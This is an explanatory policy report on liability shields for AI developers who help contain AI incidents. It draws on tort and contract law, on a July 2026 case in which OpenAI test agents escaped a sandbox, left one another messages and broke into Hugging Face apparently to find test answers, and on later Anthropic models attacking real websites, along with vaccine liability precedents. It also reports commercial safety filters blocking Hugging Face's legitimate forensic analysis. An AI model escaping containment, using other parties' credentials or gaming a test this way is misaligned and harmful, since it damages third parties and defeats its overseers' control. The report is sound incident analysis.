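# Should AI developers who help contain an AI incident be protected from lawsuits?

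## What containing an AI incident involves, and how those who help can be sued

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm to people, property or other parties' computer systems. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, as distinct from preventing it or compensating people afterwards. AI developers, the companies that build and run the models, are often the best equipped to do this. They can switch a model off, read the records of what it did, or supply another model to help trace the damage. Any of these steps can lead to a lawsuit from customers who lose a service, people whose data the developer passes on, or someone injured by a hurried repair.

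In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. It was one of several such failures disclosed that summer, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. There are precedents for the question of whether the law should protect developers who help in such a case. American legislatures have protected vaccine makers, volunteers and companies that share information about cyber threats, and clean-up firms have fought over similar protection in court.

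Much depends on whether the helper is a responsible developer, whose own AI system caused the incident, or an uninvolved developer, whose systems did not.

### What response plans ask of developers

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) describes the developer's role in detail, though it was written when chatbots were the main product and agents were rare. It recommends that developers set thresholds for action in advance, such as evidence that someone is using the model to design a new pathogen. They should also decide who may order a shutdown and arrange fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service. Once an alarm proves real, staff should alert government agencies and other developers, judge how serious the incident is, and restrict the model.

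One of its invented cases shows how quickly developers might have to contain an incident. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to a model start producing answers unrelated to the question. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that someone is hijacking requests. With the chief executive asleep, the team's leader shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team later learns that the model itself was hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

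The same work separates containment from remediation, which means repairing the underlying fault. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling their account is containment, while changing the model so that it cannot help the next person is remediation and may take much longer. If the design has already circulated widely, containment of that incident has failed.

Other proposals give the government a role. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended a staffed hotline, government inspectors inside AI companies, a federal emergency unit and regular drills. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would go further and legally require developers to report incidents. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no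 unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency would then coordinate containment where needed. Afterwards, the agency could examine the system and the company's documents, and order all relevant developers to change their safety procedures. Ortega bases the proposal on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where short reporting deadlines are normal.

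The law already requires developers to report some AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. China has issued guidelines that cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

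Incident reporting is more developed than the work that follows a report. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current response practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks for developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and regulators.

Other plans deal with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort such events into three degrees so that officials can prioritize their preparations. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers the worst cases and proposes automatic circuit-breakers,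 like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. He proposes steps of rising severity against a system that actively resists, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Most of the equipment to be isolated or shut down belongs to people other than the developer.

### The acts of containment and the legal exposure each brings

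The mildest way to contain an incident is to slow a model down or withdraw it. *Deployment Corrections* lists twenty restrictions, among them blocking single users, capping the number of prompts, filtering outputs, barring the model from browsing the web, and cutting the power to the data centre. The main legal risk is a suit for breach of contract, the failure to deliver what an agreement promises. Service contracts may guarantee that a model will be available for a minimum share of the time, and the paper advises developers to include an exception for emergencies. That exception binds only the customer who signed the contract. If an emergency call centre loses the model it relies on and a caller dies, the family can still sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

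Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days, but few customers had had time to build anything on either. *Deployment Corrections* predicted that companies would become more reluctant to withdraw models as more products came to depend on each one.

Revoking access keys is more selective. A key is a secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to a model or cloud service. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off both the thief and the customer it was stolen from. An innocent customer who loses access can claim breach of contract, and anyone hurt by the interruption can allege negligence. False alarms make both claims more likely, but waiting to rule one out gives the attacker more time.

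Responders also need logs, the records of prompts, outputs and actions that show where an agent has been. Logs contain customers' material, and privacy law limits what a firm may disclose about identifiable people. Federal wiretap law forbids intercepting communications in transit without consent. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages, though it is unsettled how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot. The act has an emergency exception that lets a company disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The exception does not cover sending messages to a private company under attack, or emergencies that threaten only data and money.

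If the logs go to rival developers, competition law also applies, because it restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade. *Deployment Corrections* warns about antitrust law in its advice on sharing safety information. In its fictional night-time case, the developer shuts down the faulty model, then urges its rivals to agree that nobody will release a new model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for the faulty one. Agreements between competitors to hold back products are a standard subject of antitrust suits, and a good motive is not a complete defence.

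A developer may lend responders a stronger model, or one with fewer restrictions. Developers train their commercial models to refuse many requests about malicious code, which hampers people analyzing an attack. If the borrowed model destroys a bystander's files, or someone gets hold of it and misuses it, the injured party can allege that the developer was negligent in lending it. The developer also risks regulatory penalties. As Zhang and colleagues note, the California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a loan arranged overnight could easily depart from that framework.

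*Deployment Corrections* warns that a fix can introduce new problems and may need long testing, for which an emergency leaves little time. Anyone harmed by a faulty fix would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent. The alternative is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to apply it to AI makers if they regard the technology as socially useful. According to the same article, norms of reasonable care are still forming. This makes negligence harder to prove, but it also makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether they are safe from liability.

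All of these acts take place on the developer's own machines or with somebody's agreement, and they do little once someone has published or stolen the model's weights. The developer can then no longer shut the model down, and containment may mean acting on another party's systems, for example by deleting a copy of an agent from a stranger's server or locking an account on a stranger's network. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it allows people who suffer sufficient loss to sue. It has no exception for private firms that mean well. The owner's consent solves this problem, but if an agent has copied itself to thousands of machines, the developer would need consent from thousands of owners.

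### The duty to rescue, and the duty of those who start

American common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, mostly allows a developer who sees an incident unfolding to do nothing. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, a suit by young athletes whose coach had abused them, Justice Kruger (2021) restated for the California Supreme Court that a person who comes upon someone drowning generally has no legal duty to help. The usual reason is individual freedom. Courts have also pointed to the difficulty of deciding whom to blame when fifty people could have attempted a rescue and none did.

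One exception to the rule concerns special relationships. A defendant may have to protect a victim who has a right to expect its protection, or restrain a dangerous person it can control. In the taekwondo case, a lower court found that the sport's governing body might owe such a duty because it registered coaches and could ban them. The court found that the US Olympic Committee did not, because it could only put pressure on the governing body. The Supreme Court approved the lower court's method but took no view on how it had been applied. By analogy, a developer that can suspend the account from which an attack is coming is more exposed to liability than one that merely knows the attacker's supplier. But the opinion does not concern AI, and a court might well see a software customer differently from a registered coach.

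The most important exception here applies to those who created the danger. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the conduct was not wrongful. A developer whose system created the danger therefore does not have a bystander's freedom to do nothing, and may have to act even if it tested the system carefully. It is less certain how much this duty would matter in practice. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell counts 32 American jurisdictions that have adopted the rule, but observes that few cases apply it.

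An uninvolved developer has no such duty until it begins to help. From then on it must use reasonable care, paid or unpaid. Werdegar (1998), in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc*, set out what an injured outsider has to prove:

- The helper undertook to provide a service to someone else.
- It should have recognised the service as necessary to protect third parties.
- It failed to use reasonable care.
- The failure led to physical harm.
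- In addition, the carelessness increased the risk, or the helper had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim, or somebody relied on the help.

The plaintiffs in that case blamed silicone breast implants for their injuries. They sued Dow Chemical, which had never made or sold the implants but had carried out toxicology research for the company that did, some of it years before the implants existed. They lost because Dow Chemical could not have foreseen the harm when it did the research. An AI developer that lends a model to a hospital during an attack would find it much harder to argue that it could not have foreseen harm to patients.

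A firm that starts to help is not obliged to continue indefinitely. Werdegar cites a bartender who twice arranged a ride home for a drunken customer and had no duty to do so again. But a developer that withdraws halfway, after others have stopped looking for help elsewhere, could face the argument that they relied on it.

An uninvolved developer therefore usually risks liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) only if it helps. This is the core of the case for legal protection, but the tort risk is limited. The helper needs only to be reasonably careful, and courts take an emergency into account when they decide what was reasonable. The undertaking rule also covers physical harm, so a business that only lost sales would struggle to use it. The helper may still have to pay to defend a suit it would eventually win. It also faces the contract, privacy and computer-crime exposure already described,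 much of which does not depend on how careful it was.

### Three sources of liability

A developer that helps contain an AI incident can be sued over the original incident, mistakes in the response, or information it reveals while helping.

Reporting an incident can give plaintiffs evidence against the developer. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer's report would describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the steps taken so far, all of which could help a plaintiff's lawyer. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers that disclose incidents do have some protection. The European code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and the US federal rules of evidence stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the defendant had been negligent.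 Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can usually demand internal documents whether or not the developer has reported the incident, so early disclosure matters most when nobody would otherwise have known that there was anyone to sue.

| Source of liability | Responsible developer | Uninvolved developer |
|---|---|---|
| The original incident | Its agents escape a test and wipe a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. | A victim claims that it noticed the attack and should have given a warning. The absence of a duty to rescue will usually defeat the claim. |
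| Mistakes in the response | It shuts down its model without notice, and an ambulance dispatcher that relied on the model fails. | It lends responders a less restricted model, which deletes a third company's files. |
| What it reveals | Logs that it gives to investigators show that staff had ignored earlier warnings. | It passes its customers' account data to the company under attack, and the customers sue over their privacy. |

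Some events will fit more than one category. If the developer responsible for an incident hesitates for six hours before withdrawing its model, the damage done in those hours is part of both the incident and a poor response. If the law protected only the response, the two sides in a lawsuit would argue over how to classify that damage.

During an emergency, a developer that offers help may also not know which column it is in. In another invented case from *Deployment Corrections*, thieves leak one company's model, and strangers use it to break through the safeguards on a second company's model, which then gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. Each company could blame the other's system. Axios points out that responsibility may also fall on a cloud provider, a business that customised the model, or the user who set it to work.

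### Forms of legal protection

A liability shield is any legal rule that removes or limits a firm's exposure to lawsuits or penalties. Immunity is the strongest kind because it bars the lawsuit, usually with stated exceptions. A safe harbour protects a firm only if it has met certain conditions, such as removing personal details from its logs before sharing them. Lawsuits then tend to be about whether the firm met those conditions.

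The exceptions to immunity usually depend on how badly the firm behaved. Suppose an engineer is revoking keys to contain an incident. Misreading a list and cutting off the wrong hospital would be ordinary negligence, which an immunity normally covers. Cutting off every hospital without opening the list might be gross negligence, an extreme lack of care that many immunities don't cover. Wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing or disregard of a known and obvious risk, such as cutting off a hospital to save time after it has called to say that patients depend on the service. If wilful misconduct is the only exception, the immunity also covers gross negligence.

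Immunity leaves the injured person to bear the loss, while other arrangements shift it to someone else. Under an indemnity, another party, often the government, promises to pay whatever a court decides the firm owes, so the victim can still sue and collect. A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people without proof that anyone was to blame. *Deployment Corrections* mentions a private variant modelled on the clubs through which shipowners pool large losses. Developers would pay into a common fund that covered part of a member's costs when it had to withdraw a model, and membership rules would be strict enough to keep out free riders.

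## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, without the safeguards of its commercial products, to measure their full ability. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. Both companies have published accounts of what they did and when, so it is possible to examine what slowed them down and whether fear of lawsuits contributed.

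### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene before the intrusion, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent had gone online when it was not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and knocked it out. Responders investigating on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, and the next day OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw the agents had exploited. Testing resumed on 7 July.

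The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 of them took part, according to a court complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI software that separates real alarms from routine noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but the company did not know which model powered them.

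OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert, this time about agents attacking the company's own research systems. Responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about replacing the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

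OpenAI admitted responsibility in a public post the next day. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect it to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who helped, and what the commercial models refused

Hugging Face did most of the containment on its own systems. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it by the time the two companies compared their findings.

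The agents were still active, and only OpenAI could stop them at their source. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. OpenAI began stopping the test that evening. Early on 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas where agents had been leaving one another messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

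It also helped Hugging Face with the forensic work and admitted the company to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models' cyber capabilities. That access would have been more useful a week earlier, when Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and according to Hugging Face the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

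Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on Hugging Face's systems. With AI, the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It advised others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It also said that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

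The most obvious way for an uninvolved developer to help with this response would have been to provide a working model, but the filters blocked that. Filters run automatically, without assessing the risk of a lawsuit, though developers may have made them strict partly because they fear liability for misuse. Developers also have many other reasons to stop strangers from using their models for hacking. A liability shield could have helped only if the developer also had a quick way to verify that the request came from Hugging Face and someone on duty with the authority to lift the filter.

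### The legal aftermath

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and wrote that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Delangue also demanded that OpenAI publish the full record of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and provide $100 million worth of computing power.

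There is no public sign that Hugging Face has sued or reached a settlement. It may now have less reason to sue. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face, and OpenAI is one of Nvidia's major customers.

In a letter of 3 August released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal reviews of the incident, records of earlier intrusions and any staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that courts could penalise the company for failing to do so, and asked it to stop all tests of the kind that had led to the break-in. Several of the requests quote OpenAI's public posts. One repeats the wording of a 28 July update in which OpenAI had volunteered that its models had used exposed credentials on other services. OpenAI had disclosed this information to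 help others understand the incident, and within a week the attorneys general were using it to specify evidence for possible lawsuits.

Three weeks after the letter, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a binding demand for documents, under the state's consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group that the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, as calls for federal intervention grew. It was the first lawsuit over the intrusion to attract wide attention. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law because its staff either knew that the agents would get into other people's systems or deliberately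 avoided knowing. The group also alleges unfair business practices, which it says diverted work and resources to responding to the incident. It wants a court order against such conduct. A California law passed in 2025 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted on their own.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

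A law that protected only containment would not have blocked either suit, because both concern how OpenAI developed and tested its models. The state's suit also concerns what the company told the public. OpenAI's containment carried little legal risk by comparison. The models it switched off were internal, so no customer could claim breach of contract over a lost service. One step did involve an outside service, where the agents had stored files in an account using a password that the account's owner had exposed online. OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove those files. In its report, OpenAI refers to a "controlled process" for doing this but does not say who gave permission.

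### Other incidents that came to light

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also used accounts on four other services during the same episode. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed the same day that one of its customers was among the victims. Agents had first broken into that customer's application on 9 July, 19 days earlier. In its August report, OpenAI added that agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's credentials to create material on Hugging Face on 26 May, three months before the report appeared.

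California's complaint makes much broader allegations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases involving a software repository, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites, and some reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those cases public.

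On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic first disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts and identified four such incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one of them a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but this only partly excuses the attacks, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked. Anthropic says that it notified everyone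 affected. It had to search old transcripts to find the incidents, which suggests that its staff had not recognised them when they happened.

A less dangerous case took longer to become public. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and the tip does not seem to have diverted any detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. On 9 October Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including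 some run by US government agencies. It described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### What caused the delays

| Delay | Length | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert of 27 June to taking the compromised server offline | 8 days | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's report does not say why. |
| From the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible | 9 days | OpenAI did not detect the break-in, and Hugging Face did not know where it came from. |
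| Hugging Face's attempt to use commercial models | Unknown, probably hours | Safety filters blocked the log. |
| From OpenAI's discovery to its public admission | 1 day | The companies were still confirming the facts. |
| From OpenAI's discovery to ending all use of the main model | 5 days | OpenAI's report gives no reason. |
| From the false tip to telling the police | 81 days | Anthropic took more than two months to notice. |

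Slow detection accounts for the longest of these delays. Fear of lawsuits could not have stopped anyone at OpenAI from reporting the break-in at Hugging Face before they knew about it. The staff who let the test continue in June did know that something was wrong, because they had already traced the activity to the test and seen agents using a server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI's report does not explain why they advised against stopping it. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know in early July about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI told the vendor about the software flaw within a day of recognising it in July, and it admitted the intrusion just as quickly. Strong fear of lawsuits would probably have delayed both disclosures.

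In the Philadelphia case, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The company therefore knew about the tip for at most 19 days before the police knew. Lawyers may have used some of that time, but an investigation into what else the model had done would also have taken time.

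The three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face are harder to explain. Delangue later wrote that Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI lab because the agents were so sophisticated. One such lab was now asking about the attack, and before the end of 20 July Hugging Face found that lab's server in its evidence. If the companies had compared records on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test before its agents broke into more of its own systems on the 19th. Hugging Face may not have wanted to show its evidence to a possible suspect, or its lawyers may have worried about customers' data in the logs. Or perhaps nobody had yet noticed one server name among thousands of entries. OpenAI's report does not establish which explanation is right. If legal caution did play a part, the companies would have needed protection for sharing information, and Hugging Face, the victim, would have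 needed it as much as OpenAI.

Five days also passed before OpenAI ended all use of the main model. Fear of a lawsuit seems unlikely to make a company keep a dangerous internal model running. The extra version that turned up on 29 July suggests OpenAI had trouble finding every copy. Its researchers may also have been reluctant to lose the work.

Fear of liability more plausibly explains what OpenAI did and did not reveal afterwards. California's frontier AI law did not require it to report the intrusion, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes, so most of its early disclosure was voluntary. CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked OpenAI's findings, was working for the company's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigation confidential if they are sued. OpenAI also commissioned a review from two independent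 research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but according to Fortune (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the alerts OpenAI had failed to act on and its response after the intrusion. California alleges that when it demanded documents in September, OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted files.

Each of these choices has an innocent explanation. The reviewers' task was to study the models' behaviour, which was most relevant that week, and a company has security reasons to redact files about its weaknesses. Some of the incidents missing from the public count may not have affected outsiders. OpenAI also published damaging facts after the attorneys general wrote to it. In its August report, it conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before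 Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted a finding that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the intrusion. OpenAI has not said how much its lawyers held back. Any withholding came after the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped, but it may have delayed other organisations in learning that agents had been in their systems.

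## Swine flu vaccine in 1976 and the childhood vaccine injury fund

Fear of lawsuits had little visible effect on how fast OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the July 2026 intrusion, but in the summer of 1976 it delayed an emergency campaign to vaccinate the whole United States. Congress responded by making the federal government the defendant instead of the vaccine makers. Ten years later, when lawsuits over childhood vaccines threatened their supply, Congress created a no-fault compensation fund, funded by a tax on vaccines.

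The vaccine makers in 1976 were roughly in the position of an uninvolved AI developer, because they had not caused the outbreak and the government was asking for their help. The 1986 childhood vaccine law covers injuries from a firm's ordinary products, so it is closer to protecting the developer responsible for an AI incident against claims over the incident itself.

### Why the makers stopped in 1976

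Early in 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population. The government was to buy 200 million doses from four manufacturers.

The companies were already uneasy about liability. Two years earlier, in *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who caught polio after receiving a polio vaccine. Wyeth had packed a printed warning in its cartons, but the court held that it had failed to warn the person who received the vaccine. *Liability*, a chapter of the official study of the swine flu programme (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), describes how government lawyers spent that spring offering to take over the duty to warn. The companies wanted more, because they would still have to pay to defend themselves against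 baseless suits.

The health department could not promise to cover those costs. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal agencies to spend money without authority from Congress, and courts had long held that this ruled out open-ended promises to pay. The act would also limit what an official could offer an AI developer during an incident.

On 24 May Merrell, which was due to supply a quarter of the vaccine, broke off talks. A month later an insurance industry representative told officials that no manufacturer would be insured for the swine flu vaccine after 30 June. The companies refused to go without insurance and kept their vaccine in bulk instead of bottling it. Each week of waiting delayed the first injections by at least a week, which ended hopes of vaccinating anyone in July or August.

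According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the insurers worried less about large awards than about the cost of handling claims. Their contracts obliged them to defend the vaccine manufacturers in court, and nobody could estimate how many suits would follow 200 million injections. A law that only made the manufacturers likely to win would still have left the insurers paying to defend them. Officials learned of the insurers' concern late because they had dealt only with the manufacturers. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official involved, later said that he should have talked to the insurers directly and much sooner.

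The loss of insurance was clearly the immediate reason the vaccine makers stopped, though some officials had doubted that liability would drive makers away. One had pointed out that companies had been leaving the vaccine business for years for unrelated reasons. But the makers also had unusual bargaining power, because the president had promised the vaccine in an election year and the programme needed all four firms, even the smallest.

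### The government takes the makers' place

Congress passed the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* on 10 August, and it became law two days later. Anyone who blamed the vaccine for an injury had to bring their claim against the United States. They could use any legal theory that state law would have allowed against the maker, including negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The law also protected distributors, as well as clinics and health workers who gave the vaccine free of charge and followed the rules on informed consent. A company that refused to help the government defend a claim could lose its protection. The makers had to give up any profit on the swine flu vaccine.

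The vaccine makers remained responsible for their negligence. If the government paid a claim because a maker had been careless or had broken its contract, it could sue the maker to recover the money and its legal costs. Twice a year the health secretary had to tell Congress how many such recoveries the government was pursuing and why it had not pursued others. This arrangement spared injured people from having to find out which company was at fault, and it limited moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. But it depended on the government being willing to sue companies whose help it might need again.

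Vaccination began in October. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the expected epidemic had not appeared. Doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that the benefits would have far outweighed this small risk if swine flu had been spreading. David Sencer led the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) during the campaign. With no epidemic, the reports of Guillain-Barré ended the programme.

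A later study, *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, cites an estimate of about ten extra cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations in 1976. The campaign gave about 45 million injections, which implies roughly 450 extra cases.

Compensation came slowly. In *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979), GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted more than 3,000 claims seeking $3.16 billion. By December 1978 the government had paid 11 of them, a total of $36,600. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) reported almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. The Justice Department took an average of 403 days to recommend how to handle a claim, partly because claimants were slow to send information and partly because it lacked staff for medical review.

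People filed about one claim for every 11,000 injections, far fewer than the millions the insurers had imagined, but the sums they demanded were large enough to alarm an insurer.

In the lawsuits, the government agreed that people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination did not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they still had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. One man fell ill 16 weeks after his injection, and causation was the only issue in his case.

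### The lawsuits behind the 1986 act

The 1976 law covered a single vaccine. In the early 1980s parents began to sue the makers of DTP, a routine childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), saying the vaccine had caused seizures and brain damage. A 1982 television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, spread the accusation. *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP)* (Orenstein, 2026), a history presented to an immunisation conference, lists 3 suits against vaccine makers in 1981 and 219 in 1985. The plaintiffs in 1985 asked for $3.2 billion.

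Two of the three American makers of DTP left the market, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). The remaining maker, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. Lederle's estimate and the sums in the lawsuits reflect what makers feared they might owe rather than what courts ordered them to pay. Orenstein also reports that the number of companies making vaccines in the United States fell from 18 in 1980 to 4 within a few years. Liability may not fully explain the decline, since the number was already falling before the DTP suits began.

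Parents had their own complaints about the courts, where claims were expensive and hard to prove. Congress addressed both problems in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986.

### How the injury fund works

The money comes from a tax on vaccines. Each dose is taxed 75 cents for each disease it prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that helps to run the programme. Makers pay the tax but include it in their prices.

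An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, and the vaccine's maker takes no part in the case. A special master, an official who acts much like a judge, hears it in the US Court of Federal Claims. The law allows at most eight special masters nationwide.

Most of the simplification comes from the Vaccine Injury Table. For each vaccine, the table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they should appear. If a petitioner's injury matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. A petitioner with an unlisted injury can still win, but has to show a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. No petitioner has to show that the vaccine was defective or the maker careless.

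With small exceptions, a person must go through this process before suing a vaccine maker. When it ends, the petitioner can accept the result and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. A petitioner may also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. In court, a maker that followed federal rules is generally protected from claims that it gave inadequate warnings and from punitive damages, which go beyond the cost of the injury to punish the defendant. A maker loses these protections if it committed fraud or withheld information from regulators.

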